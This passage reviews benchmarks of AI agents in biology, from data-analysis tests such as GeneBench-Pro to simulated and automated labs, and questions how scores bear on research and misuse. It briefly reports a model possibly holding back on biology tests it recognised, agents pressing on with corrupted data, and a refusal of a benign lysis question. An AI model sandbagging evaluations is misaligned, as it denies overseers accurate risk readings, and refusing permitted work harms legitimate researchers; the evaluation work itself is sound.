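Liu and colleagues describe LifeSciBench scores as evidence of ability on realistic tasks, not as an estimate of effects on actual research. The benchmark omits many specialised fields and doesn't capture collaboration between fields, the production of new data or budget limits. Liu and colleagues want future studies to test whether the scores correlate with results in working laboratories. Until someone does that, a company can't infer from a ten-point gain on LifeSciBench that its drug programme will move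 faster.

The LifeSciBench scores discussed here all come from OpenAI, and outsiders have limited means of checking them because licensing, privacy and biological safety may restrict the release of the tasks. Jiao told Buntz that OpenAI would put portions of LifeSciBench on independent leaderboards, where other developers could use them. OpenAI has already done something similar with *GeneBench-Pro*.

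### Conflicting scores from June, and later results

OpenAI published two very different sets of LifeSciBench results within two weeks. The system card of 3 June lists "pass@1" scores of 63.4% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.5. Pass@1 normally means the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, which should be close to the pass rate in the paper of 17 June, but the figures are far apart.

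| Source and measure | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card, 3 June, "pass@1" | 63.4% | 58.8% | 4.6 points |
| Paper, 17 June, normalized score | 57.6% | 51.9% | 5.7 points |
| Paper, 17 June, pass rate | 36.1% | 25.7% | 10.4 points |

Neither document explains the discrepancy. The paper calls its model simply GPT-Rosalind, so the two documents may report results for different versions. But that can't be the main reason, because GPT-5.5's figure is 33 points lower in the second document than in the first.

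The system card more likely reports a different measure. Its figures are much closer to the normalized scores than to the pass rates, both in level and in the gap between the two models. OpenAI may have reported average rubric points under the wrong label. The card doesn't define a pass mark, so OpenAI may instead have used a lower one.

Even if an average was mislabelled, a difference of six or seven points would remain, so something else probably changed as well, possibly the tasks. On 3 June, OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* (2026) listed six workflow areas, with translation and communication combined, whereas the paper has seven. Splitting a category wouldn't alone change any score, but it suggests that OpenAI was still revising the benchmark. The validation results also differ slightly between sources. The paper reports that 86.8% of reviewers strongly agreed that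 the tasks were realistic, while OpenAI's announcement, published the same day as the paper, gives 90.4%. The system card most likely reports average scores from an earlier version of the benchmark, but only OpenAI could confirm that.

The GPT-6 Astra announcement reports scores of 60.3% for that model and 59.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't state the measure, and a footnote calls the test "LifeSciBench Gold v1", which may be a different set of tasks. If these are pass rates comparable with those in the paper, the pass rate of OpenAI's general models more than doubled after GPT-5.5, from 25.7% to about 60%. If they are instead comparable with the system card's figures, the general models barely improved, from 58.8% to 59.9% and then 60.3%, and both newer models are still behind GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

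OpenAI has since also released a new specialised model. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, has a section on applied life-sciences research. The June card reported LifeSciBench under the same heading.

The reading with almost no progress fits the numbers better, but it would be odd if the models had barely improved at biology, since the pass rate on GeneBench-Pro more than doubled between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The rubrics may be holding down the LifeSciBench average. If many of them award points for details that the prompt doesn't request, even excellent answers will score well below 100%, and better models will gain little. Scores from human experts on the same tasks would show roughly how high an excellent answer can score.

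## From raw data to a checkable conclusion

Some of the uncertainty about LifeSciBench scores comes from the AI model that marks the answers. Data analysis tasks can avoid this if they have one right answer, such as a number or the name of a gene, because a short program can compare the agent's answer with the key. This is called deterministic grading, because the same answer always gets the same mark. Such tasks are hard to design, since two competent analysts can get different numbers from the same data.

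### BixBench

BixBench's answers come from analyses that people had already done. Rodriques and colleagues collected 53 scenarios from working bioinformaticians, each with a hypothesis and the data and code the analyst used to test it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted questions about each analysis, and human analysts approved, edited or rejected them, which left 296 questions. An agent gets the data and must run its own analysis to find the answer.

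At the launch in March 2025, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 17% of the questions correctly, and one built on GPT-4o answered 9%. On a multiple-choice version, both did only slightly better than chance and about as well as models that answered without looking at the data. Taking the majority answer from ten runs didn't help, which suggests that the agents were repeating the same mistakes.

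Rodriques and colleagues wrote that saturation of BixBench would signify a major breakthrough. Thirteen months later, *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) listed BixBench among biology benchmarks that were "increasingly saturated". The best model tested on GeneBench's longer problems passed only a third of them. Agents had become good at short analyses with a well-defined question, but they still failed most analyses that required them to work out what was wrong with the data.

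### Finished pipelines and corrupted data

BioAgent Bench has ten tasks, each a complete pipeline, such as finding the genetic variant behind a case of cystic fibrosis. Several standard programs can find the variant, each with different steps, so Fa and colleagues needed a grader that would accept any of them. They used GPT-5.1, which compares the agent's final table with the expected one and estimates from the agent's files how many of the required steps it completed. The grader's instructions prioritize finishing the pipeline over getting the numbers right. Only four of the ten tasks have an answer a program could mark right or wrong.

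Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the required steps, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90%. GLM-4.7 completed 82.5%, the most of any open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

These completion rates say little about whether the results were correct. Fa and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 four times on nine of the tasks and compared the genes, pathways or species that it reported. They measured the overlap between two runs, $A$ and $B$, with the Jaccard index:

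$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If two runs each list ten genes and have five in common, they name 15 different genes between them, so $J$ is 5/15, or 0.33. The average over the nine tasks was 0.48. (Fa and colleagues give 0.43, which matches the same total divided by ten tasks instead of nine.) The three tasks with a clear right answer averaged 0.89, and the other six averaged 0.28. Some of the disagreement may come from legitimate choices of method, but a scientist who ran the agent once would have no sign that another run would differ.

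Fa and colleagues also corrupted some of the input files. The agent noticed the problem in seven of the ten tasks, but in at least four of those it carried on anyway, for example by switching to another analysis or downloading replacement reference data. It didn't notice in the other three, so it kept working after receiving corrupted data in at least seven of the ten tasks. In the cystic fibrosis task, the sample information was scrambled and contradicted the prompt, but the agent still produced an answer, which was wrong.

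Another test added a decoy file that the agent should have ignored. The agent used the decoy in two of the ten tasks. In one, it loaded every file whose name had a certain ending, and so included one for the wrong organism. Padding the prompt with related but unnecessary text did more damage, reducing completion by 28 percentage points on average. On three tasks, completion fell by 100 points as the agent restated the task several times and then stopped.

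Each of these tests ran each task only once, and completion on one padded task rose by 75 points, so the figures are a poor guide to how often such failures happen. The type of corruption also matters. Some files were so badly damaged that the software crashed, which stops any agent. The more worrying files loaded normally but contained implausible values. An agent that turned them into a neat final table could still score well on completion, although a laboratory would be better served by one that stopped and reported the problem.

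### How GeneBench arrives at one right answer

GeneBench, which OpenAI published in April 2026, has 103 problems in genetics and related fields. The agent gets data files and a definition of the quantity to estimate, but no method or internet access. A program checks each value in the answer, and all of them must be right.

OpenAI simulated all the data. Its paper on the expanded version, *GeneBench-Pro*, explains why real data can make a benchmark look harder than it is. At any step of a real analysis, a competent analyst may make a choice that is as good as the benchmark designer's but leads to a different answer. If this happened 10% of the time at each of six steps, even a perfect analyst would pass only 53% of the problems. The benchmark would then partly measure agreement with its designer, not just skill at long analyses.

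OpenAI's method for building a problem is roughly as follows:

1. Choose a common type of analysis and a quantity that would matter to a real decision.
2. Write a program that generates the data, including faults that the analyst has to find.
3. Run the intended analysis on the generated files. Its result becomes the answer key.
4. Write a prompt that defines the quantity without hinting at the method.
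5. Run ablations, which repeat the analysis with a step left out or changed. Serious mistakes should give clearly different answers, and harmless variations should give nearly the same one.
6. Let AI models attempt the problem, look through their work for shortcuts or valid routes that the designers missed, and revise.

Li and Ho count the decision points in each problem, and the median is six. A choice counts as a decision point only if the data contain enough evidence to settle it and a plausible wrong choice would change the answer.

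### A cholesterol problem from start to finish

Li and Ho publish one problem in full, about an invented study of LDL cholesterol, the kind that raises the risk of heart disease. All 520 people invited have a finger-prick cholesterol test, and 235 of them later come to a clinic for a more accurate one. The files also record 60 genetic variants, places where people's DNA differs. Each person carries zero, one or two copies of a given version.

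The agent has to name the variant most strongly linked to LDL, estimate how much each copy of the variant raises LDL, and give the average LDL of everyone invited. All three answers refer to untreated LDL, but some people take statins, which lower LDL.

The agent therefore has to work out what the clinic results would have been without statins. The files include an earlier, untreated LDL measurement for 100 of the people who attended. The clinic result is 0.12 mg/dL below the untreated one among those with the fewest prescription refills, and 37.31 mg/dL below it among those with the most, so the correction has to vary between statin users. The agent can use these 100 people to fit a formula that predicts untreated LDL from the clinic test, the finger-prick test and the refills, and apply it to all 235.

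Those 235 people aren't typical of the 520. Only 15% of the fifth with the lowest finger-prick results came to the clinic, compared with 76% of the fifth with the highest. The agent has to estimate each person's probability of attending, $\hat\pi_i$, and give each person who attended the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\bar A}{\hat\pi_i},$$

where $\bar A$ is the overall attendance rate, 45%. Someone with a 15% chance of attending counts three times, standing in for similar people who stayed away, and someone with a 76% chance counts about 0.6 times. Weighting lowers the average LDL from 129.65 to 123.09 mg/dL.

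The data for two of the variants also contain planted errors. Variant 18 has no reading for 15% of the people who attended, well above the usual limit of 5%. Variant 19 has a reading for everyone, but the numbers of people with zero, one and two copies are far from the Hardy–Weinberg proportions, which geneticists expect in a large population. This is a common sign of misread samples. Both are damaged versions of variant 42, the only one that affects LDL in the simulation. An agent that skips these checks will pick variant 18, and one that checks only for missing readings will pick variant 19.

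Finally, the agent fits a weighted regression for each remaining variant,

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta,\delta} \sum_i w_i\left(\hat U_i - \alpha - \beta G_i - \delta^\top X_i\right)^2,$$

where $\hat U_i$ is a person's predicted untreated LDL, $G_i$ the number of copies, and $X_i$ a set of other factors such as age and sex. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of each copy. Variant 42 has the strongest link, with an effect of 9.96 mg/dL. To pass, an answer must name variant 42, give an effect within 0.40 of that figure and give an average within 1.00 of 123.09.

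The ablations show what happens to an agent that gets only part of this right. All of these analyses pick variant 42.

| Analysis | Effect per copy (mg/dL) | Average LDL (mg/dL) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended analysis | 9.96 | 123.09 | Pass |
| Age, sex and body mass left out of the prediction formula | 10.27 | 123.36 | Pass |
| Clinic results as measured, no weighting | 4.56 | 110.48 | Fail |
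| 30 mg/dL added for reported statin use, no weighting | 4.77 | 123.12 | Fail |
| Untreated LDL predicted, no weighting | 8.28 | 129.65 | Fail |
| Refills left out of the prediction formula | 9.28 | 122.84 | Fail |
| Age, sex and other factors left out of the final regression | 10.63 | 123.09 | Fail |

Researchers would use such a result to decide whether the variant deserves further study, perhaps as a lead for a new drug. If they used the clinic results as measured, they would find less than half the effect and might drop a good lead. They would pursue the wrong variant if they skipped the checks on the variants. The analysis that adds 30 mg/dL gets the average almost exactly right by luck, which is a good reason to require all three answers.

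The design works well here, but the answer is less unique than it looks. The simulation gave variant 42 an effect of 10.8 mg/dL, yet an agent that reported this true figure would fail. Li and Ho mark answers against the result of the intended analysis because the data contain random variation, so nobody could recover the true figure exactly. That is reasonable, but it makes an answer "correct" only if it is close to what the designers' method gives. The last analysis in the table fails with 10.63, although this is closer to the true figure than the answer key is.

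The variant checks also depend on the analyst's choice of cut-off. Li and Ho reject variants whose departure from the expected proportions has a probability below one in a million. Variant 19's probability is about one in two million, so an analyst who used a cut-off of one in ten million would keep it and fail. This seems to conflict with Li and Ho's rule that similar reasonable cut-offs should give the same answer, although a careful analyst might notice that variant 19 stands out.

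### Scores on GeneBench and GeneBench-Pro

GPT-5.5 solved the cholesterol problem in 42% of its runs, well above its average. For GeneBench-Pro, published in June 2026, OpenAI dropped three fatally flawed problems from the original set, substantially redesigned 54 and added 29, and scores fell sharply.

| Model | GeneBench | GeneBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 8.9% |
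| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 33.2% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | – | 31.5% |

In September, OpenAI reported scores of 37.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score was higher than in June, so the test or the set-up had probably changed. The 4.8-point gain between the two models is therefore more informative than either score. When OpenAI launched the benchmark, it suggested that models might saturate it by the end of 2026, but the September results were well behind that pace. OpenAI gave the independent tester Artificial Analysis mostly harder problems, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 16.3% of the problems in the Artificial Analysis set.

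GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate of 28.7% is an average over problems that it solved at very different rates. In about ten attempts at each problem, it never solved 46% of them and solved 30% at least half the time. The number of decision points explains little of this variation. On GeneBench, longer problems had lower pass rates, but the correlation was only −0.22. GPT-5.5 solved one problem with six decision points in 75% of its runs and never solved several with four.

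The models' written explanations give a better idea of what goes wrong. Li and Ho found that models usually notice a fault in the data but often fail to adjust their analysis for it. In one problem, the files give the effect of a genetic variant with the wrong sign. GPT-5.4 noticed this and corrected the sign for its calculations, but reported the original, wrong direction in its answer. GPT-5.5 used the corrected sign in both its calculations and its answer.

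Even unreliable agents could be valuable if attempts are cheap. Reviewers estimated that an expert would need 20 to 40 hours for a typical problem. An AI attempt costs a few dollars, and Li and Ho calculate that AI remains far cheaper than an expert even after dividing that cost by the pass rate. But this assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded, and a scientist with new data has no answer key like the benchmark's.

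### Conclusions from real data: scBench-Long

scBench-Long keeps real data and makes the answers coarser. Its 21 tasks come from published studies of individual cells, including work on melanoma and lung tumours. LatchBio kept a published conclusion only if its team could reproduce it from the data supplied to the agent. The agent answers from a fixed vocabulary, typically the names of cell types or genes and the direction of a change, so a program can mark it. Two analysts might calculate slightly different values and still agree on which cells respond to a tumour.

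LatchBio tested 17 combinations of model and harness, with three runs per task. Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness passed the most runs, 16 of 63 (25%), followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 14. The two-pass gap is far too small to rank them. Even if all 63 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the top score would run from about 16% to 37%.

The harness mattered about as much as the choice between leading models. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 13 runs in PI, a simpler open-source harness. GPT-5.4 passed six runs in PI and two in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.5 passed ten in each but solved different tasks.

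In the melanoma tasks, agents often made a mistake that would be hard to find with simulated data. When looking for immune cells that recognise the tumour, they relied on genes that the scientific literature links to such cells. This prior knowledge led them away from better evidence in the experimental data, namely which cells were physically attached to tumour cells and which had multiplied.

### Checkable answers and valid alternatives

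Eleven outside experts reviewed 84 problems for GeneBench-Pro, and the faults they found show how hard it is to make an answer both unique and fair. OpenAI withdrew two of the problems. In one problem, the answer key came from an incorrect version of a standard method, so an agent that used the method properly could have failed. In another, the reviewer found a defensible way to handle uncertain ancestry that the grader would have rejected, and OpenAI changed the grader to accept it. Some of these faults had survived the ablations, which can only test alternatives that the designers thought of. The April scores on GeneBench may therefore include some correct answers marked as wrong.

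OpenAI fixed several other problems by adding detail to the prompt. For example, when two types of DNA reading gave contradictory evidence, the revised prompt specified which to use. The added detail makes the marking fairer, but it also removes a decision that a working analyst would have to make alone. BixBench3 goes much further by prescribing the whole method.

The reviewers also saw a full description of each problem's design, so they could judge whether the intended solution was sound. But their approval doesn't show that an expert with only the prompt and the data would find that solution. Neither GeneBench paper gives scores for human experts, so it is unclear how many of the unsolved problems a good analyst could solve. The 47 problems that nobody outside OpenAI reviewed don't seem to be unusually unfair, since GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34% of them and 26% of the reviewed ones. But OpenAI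 didn't choose the two groups at random, and it asked reviewers how to make problems harder.

Li and Ho acknowledge that their simulated data don't reproduce the missing documentation and peculiarities of real studies. A striking fault in a simulated file is probably there because the designer wants the agent to deal with it, while real files are full of oddities that make no difference. GeneBench-Pro's prompts falsely state that the data came from a real experiment, perhaps to stop the model from hunting for planted clues. They also falsely state that the quality of its reasoning will count towards the grade.

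All-or-nothing marking also hides partial progress. An agent that gets six of seven decisions right scores the same as one that fails at the start. OpenAI defends this by arguing that a wrong final answer is useless to someone who has to act on it. That makes sense for measuring automation, but an expert might still be able to use the correct parts, as with LifeSciBench.

A failure on GeneBench-Pro is better evidence of a scientific mistake than a failure on a benchmark built from real data, where the agent may have chosen another valid method. But a pass on GeneBench-Pro is weaker evidence that the agent could handle a real study than a pass on a real-data benchmark.

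### EUREKA-Bench

Another solution is to leave the method open and check how well it works. OpenAI does this in EUREKA-Bench, an internal test described in the GPT-6.2 safety report that Turner (2026) quotes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The model has to invent and program a new method for a prediction task in computational biology, such as predicting how stable a protein is. OpenAI then measures the method's accuracy on results the model hasn't seen, so a method can score well even if the test's designers never thought of it.

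OpenAI grades the novelty of the method separately from accuracy. A combined score could make a model that gets high accuracy with a standard technique look the same as one that proposes something original that doesn't work. A program can easily check accuracy, but novelty is much harder to grade because the grader has to know what other researchers have tried and decide how different a method must be to count as new.

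OpenAI runs the test partly for safety reasons. It argues that open-ended creativity could lead a model to dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate, and that producing a new and accurate method is a useful sign of that creativity. The tasks are ordinary prediction problems, so a high score would be only indirect evidence of danger.

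## Laboratory work: troubleshooting, reading results and simulated experiments

An AI agent that helps in a wet lab has to work out why an experiment failed, interpret messy results and choose what to try next. Developers test these skills mostly in writing, because grading a written answer takes moments and running an experiment can take weeks.

### How far a written test can measure tacit knowledge

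Tacit knowledge is unwritten know-how that people learn by doing. In a lab, it includes how hard to shake a tube and what healthy cells look like under a microscope. Singhal's article for the lab-software company Benchling, *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, gives the example of CRISPR, a method of editing genes. A scientist can learn how CRISPR works from a textbook, but not how to work out why their cells died.

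Some of this know-how could be written down but hasn't been. For example, a scientist could explain in one sentence that a certain step fails if the sample gets warm. The rest depends on manual and visual skill that no description can fully convey. A written test can only cover the first kind, because every question needs an answer key, and writing the key requires putting the knowledge into words.

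For one multiple-choice test in the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card, OpenAI defines tacit-knowledge questions as those that a person could answer only by working in the field, for example by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing the right people. It defines troubleshooting questions as those whose answers only people who have tried the protocol know. Both kinds of answer can be written down, so a high score shows that a model knows things that few people have published. The score doesn't measure whether a person could use that knowledge at the bench, which researchers study in trials with human novices.

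### Finding the mistake in a protocol

ProtocolQA began as a set of multiple-choice questions in FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench*. OpenAI took 108 of them and removed the options, so the model must write a short answer. Each question presents a common published protocol with an egregious error added, describes the result and asks how to fix the procedure. In its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reports that 19 scientists, all with a PhD and more than a year of wet-lab experience, answered the same questions. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus score was 54%.

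For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves. To avoid published protocols, they had to significantly change several steps of any procedure that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions for each protocol, 156 in all. Each question describes a realistic mistake, such as breaking up a sample with poor technique, and the failure that followed. Twelve other PhD experts took the test, and OpenAI uses their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as a reference point for models, which is roughly the third-best score among the 12.

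Labwork Bench uses proprietary data from real protocols. It tests whether a model can link a change in a procedure to a change in the outcome, which matters both for improving a working experiment and for repairing a failed one. OpenAI lists it among its tests of usefulness and lists ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench among its tests of risk, although all three test how a change to a protocol affects the result. The June card gives neither the number of questions in Labwork Bench nor a human score. OpenAI's October addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 has sections on the other two benchmarks but none on Labwork Bench.

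| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 37.3% | 36.7% | Median 42%, consensus 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 44.1% | 49.6% | 80th percentile 36.4% |
| Labwork Bench | 55.8% | – | – |

GPT-5.5 scored below the median expert at repairing well-known protocols but above most experts at repairing unpublished ones. This is surprising because OpenAI designed TroubleshootingBench, the test with unpublished protocols, to depend more on hands-on experience. The shortfall on well-known protocols could be chance, since that test has 108 questions and the model's score of about 37% has a standard error of almost 5 points.

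TroubleshootingBench covers four fields, which may give models an advantage over experts. An expert in one field may know little about the others, whereas a model's training data cover all four. Scientists who had used a particular protocol for years would set a much higher standard for questions about it.

ProtocolQA may also have a practical ceiling well below 100%. The original version was multiple-choice, so the right answer only had to be better than the other options. Without those options, a scientist can suggest a sensible fix that isn't in the answer key. This would explain why even the experts' consensus reached only 54%. It would also explain why GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Pro and the specialised GPT-Rosalind-5.5 are within one point of each other on ProtocolQA but nine points apart on TroubleshootingBench. Contamination doesn't seem to have helped the models much. FutureHouse made most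 of LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA, public, yet the models score lower on ProtocolQA than on TroubleshootingBench.

Both tests give the model a written description of the failure, whereas the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, also uses images. The model therefore doesn't have to look at the result and recognise that it is wrong, which a scientist at the bench has to do first.

### Reading raw results

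OpenAI published BioBasicsBench on 6 November 2026. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, OpenAI and the enzyme-design company Ligo drew the benchmark's 100 tasks from real experiments. The agent gets raw results, either images of gels, plates and microscope slides or readings from instruments. It has to read the data, find errors and judge whether the evidence is strong enough for a conclusion.

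GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 66.7% of the available points, up from 43.8% for the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the higher score doesn't make the model's judgement reliable in a lab. It says the model still needs to improve at reading images, checking controls and applying the context of the experiment.

Two of Astra's failures had different causes. The first involved colonies, the visible spots that microbes form as they multiply on a plate. Scientists often test several colonies to find one that carries the DNA they want. Colonies with and without that DNA give different patterns of bands in an image. Astra could tell the two patterns apart, so a sharper image would not have helped. It chose the wrong colony because it confused which pattern belonged to which kind.

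In the second, Astra had to count colonies. It missed some and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. These two kinds of error partly cancel out, so the total can be close to correct even when many individual colonies are wrong. For example, if a plate has 100 colonies and an agent misses 10 and invents 22, its total is 112, only 12% too high despite 32 mistakes. If it had invented only 10, the total would have been exactly right. A test that scores only the total would not detect these errors, and neither would a scientist who didn't look at the marked image.

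Agents can also read the most obvious feature of a result correctly but ignore the rest. In one LabBench task, Reilly and colleagues asked agents to choose between two ways of preparing DNA, using graphs of the resulting fragment sizes. All five agents chose the preparation with the larger main peak and ignored a broad shoulder beside it, which came from DNA that the process had failed to cut. The lab had chosen the other preparation, whose graph had no shoulder.

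### Choosing an experiment and predicting its result

On LabBench, agents met 47% of the criteria that required them to identify what something was, but only 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent met any of the 13 criteria on which experiment should come first. The answer key is what the lab actually decided, so some of the agents' choices may have been reasonable alternatives.

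Reilly and colleagues checked whether the answer key was unreasonable by giving GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint on each of five decisions that every agent had got wrong. With the hints, Astra got all five right. In one task, a compound had set off an unusually strong early signal in cells, but nobody had tested whether the signal caused the compound's effect. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. Astra's score rose from 4 to 15 points out of 20 with a hint to put first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander.

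The results with hints suggest that the lab's decisions were reasonable, since Astra agreed with them once it looked at the right evidence. But people who knew the answers wrote the hints, and knowing which evidence matters is much of what makes an experienced scientist valuable. Reilly and colleagues also ran each hinted task only once, and Astra might have got one or two of the decisions right on a second attempt without hints.

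Bio-Probe, an internal test in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), examines whether a model can predict how experiments will turn out, which would help scientists choose between them. According to the card, as quoted by Turner, seven academics gave OpenAI 21 results that they had not yet made public, from experiments they had run in 2025 or 2026. The model gets the background and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

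This is a good defence against contamination, and the key comes from an experiment instead of an expert's opinion about what should happen. But a probability takes some care to mark. One standard measure is the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives for experiment $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the result supports the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A model that answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

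A model can beat 0.25 without being able to tell a good hypothesis from a bad one. If 15 of the 21 experiments supported their hypotheses, a model that answered 71% every time would score 0.20, but it wouldn't help a researcher decide which hypothesis to test. A fair assessment would compare the model with this constant guess, and preferably also with scientists in the same fields.

The set is also very small, with only 21 results. If each hypothesis had an even chance of being right, random guessing would get at least 14 correct about 9% of the time, so a model that got 14 right would not be clearly better than chance. Results from the same academic may resemble each other, which would make the effective sample size even smaller. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, and it is too small to support much more than that.

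### A simulated laboratory

Sequitur Research's test for OpenAI combines these skills in one long task. In a simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings. The work would take several weeks in a real lab. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, all without human steering once a run had started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility where the model could call on several sources of support.

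The test measures how much of the work the model can complete on its own. OpenAI says in the published description that it has not yet set a threshold for concerning uplift, so no score would by itself trigger a decision. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers other biology tests of the same model, found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change.

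A simulation can include only the problems its designers thought of. In a real lab, a sample may spoil for a reason nobody identifies, or a machine may deliver slightly less liquid than its display indicates. The model also never performs a physical movement, so the simulation, like a written test, can't assess the physical part of tacit knowledge. It also assumes a well-resourced facility, which removes obstacles such as missing equipment and late deliveries.

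In a real lab, someone nearby can sort out a trivial problem, but a simulation may not offer that help. A model might fail a simulated run because of an awkward command that would never come up at a real bench. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and a simulated lab would be easier to recognise as a test than a real one. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that the model may have held back on the biology tests.

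AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), a chemistry benchmark from November 2026, suggests how large the gap between simulation and reality can be. Its developers connected seven models to automated labs at two sites and ran 4,079 real experiments. In one type of task, the model had to find a mixture of liquids with a given colour, usually within 12 rounds. The developers also built a simulated copy of each lab, adjusted using real measurements. DeepTech reports that GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimisation in simulation and 16.46 on the real equipment.

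The model's planning can't explain the whole gap between its results in simulation and in the lab. On the four-liquid task, 3 of 54 runs in Sydney met the target, against 15 on the corresponding task in Singapore, so the equipment probably mattered a lot. Some of the measurement noise might have kept any planner from meeting the target. Still, the simulators closely copied simple chemical set-ups, and they made the model look far more capable than it was in the lab. Living cells vary much more than coloured liquids, so simulations of cell work could be even less realistic.

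AISLE also came close to measuring manual skill. In one task, the models controlled a machine that dispensed measured amounts of resin. Their combined success rate fell from 86.9% to 32.9% as the resin got thicker. Technicians learn to handle thick liquids through practice, and a written question probably couldn't test that skill.

### Models directing real experiments

Models have nevertheless directed real biological experiments with good results. *ABC-Bench* tested programs written by a language model on a real liquid-handling robot in three experiments, and each time the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequence. Three successes are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that some of the code works outside a simulator.

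In December 2025, OpenAI reported an experiment it did with Red Queen Bio, which Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes as a biosecurity startup. GPT-5 suggested changes to a molecular cloning procedure over several rounds, and human scientists carried out each round. By the end, the procedure was 79 times as efficient as at the start. The significance of a 79-fold gain depends heavily on the starting point. For example, a procedure that works once in a thousand attempts could improve 79-fold and still fail more than 90% of the time.

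OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks automated the physical work as well. GPT-5 designed recipes for making a protein without living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested them and returned the results. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 recipes and cut the cost of the protein by about 40%, from $698 per gram with the previous best recipe to $422 (Machine Herald, 2026). This is a real improvement that Ginkgo could measure directly, but comparing the new recipe with the previous best doesn't show how much of the gain came from GPT-5. A standard search program with the same robots and 36,000 attempts might also have found a cheaper recipe.

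These successes are compatible with the poor choices on LabBench because a bad choice matters much less when a system can test thousands of recipes per round. Most of the recipes can fail as long as the system measures them accurately and learns from the best, whereas a lab that can run only one experiment this month needs the agent to choose well the first time.

Automation also needs an agent that notices when the equipment has changed. In some AISLE runs, the developers secretly introduced an error in how much liquid the machine dispensed. The models got back to the target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. Gemini, which had the best score for optimisation on real equipment, did not recover in any of its three runs. Claude retested an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and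 recovered only in the last round. Kimi also noticed the mismatch but treated it as noise, and never recovered.

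## Whether skill at legitimate biology carries over to misuse

Much of biology is dual-use, which is the basis of an argument that ordinary research benchmarks also provide evidence about misuse:

1. Legitimate and harmful projects share many research steps.
2. Workflow benchmarks measure how well a model does those steps.
3. A model that gets better at those steps in legitimate work also gets better at them in harmful work.
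4. A rising score on a workflow benchmark is therefore a warning that the model could give an attacker more help.

### Do the projects share their steps?

Legitimate biology and misuse can both involve joining pieces of DNA, growing cells, and checking and fixing experiments. OpenAI relies on this overlap when it uses harmless material to test for dangerous abilities. The three organisms in its simulated laboratory were harmless stand-ins, so the result is evidence about risk only if work on them resembles work on something dangerous.

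The overlap can also make a legitimate request look suspicious. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on the researcher's blog bede.im, reports that the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked six models how a soap-like compound breaks open human cells in patient samples, a step that helps laboratories find microbial DNA. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the other five models answered. The refusal is only weak evidence that an attacker would need the same step, because a request's wording may trigger a safeguard regardless of the request's purpose.

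Requests are easier to classify when they are clearly benign or clearly high-risk. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test with benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts, in which GPT-5.6 Sol responded correctly to 99% of the benign prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones. Most of the research steps that legitimate work and misuse share are dual-use, so the wording of a request may not reveal the person's intentions.

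The main objection to the first premise is that a harmful project also has steps with no legitimate counterpart, such as thinking of something harmful to make. OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to seek such ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, using short, open-ended prompts like those of an attacker with no specialised knowledge. According to the system card, as quoted by Turner, the experts found the model weak at this because it struggled to combine known biological concepts into new threats. A model can be good at research tasks but bad at this part of a harmful project. However, the test involved only two experts and basic prompts, so it doesn't show what a specialist could get from the model.

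Some simple arithmetic shows how much this objection achieves. Let $S$ be the probability that someone completes the shared steps, and $H$ the probability that they complete the steps found only in the harmful project. If the two are independent, the probability of completing the whole project is

$$P = S \times H.$$

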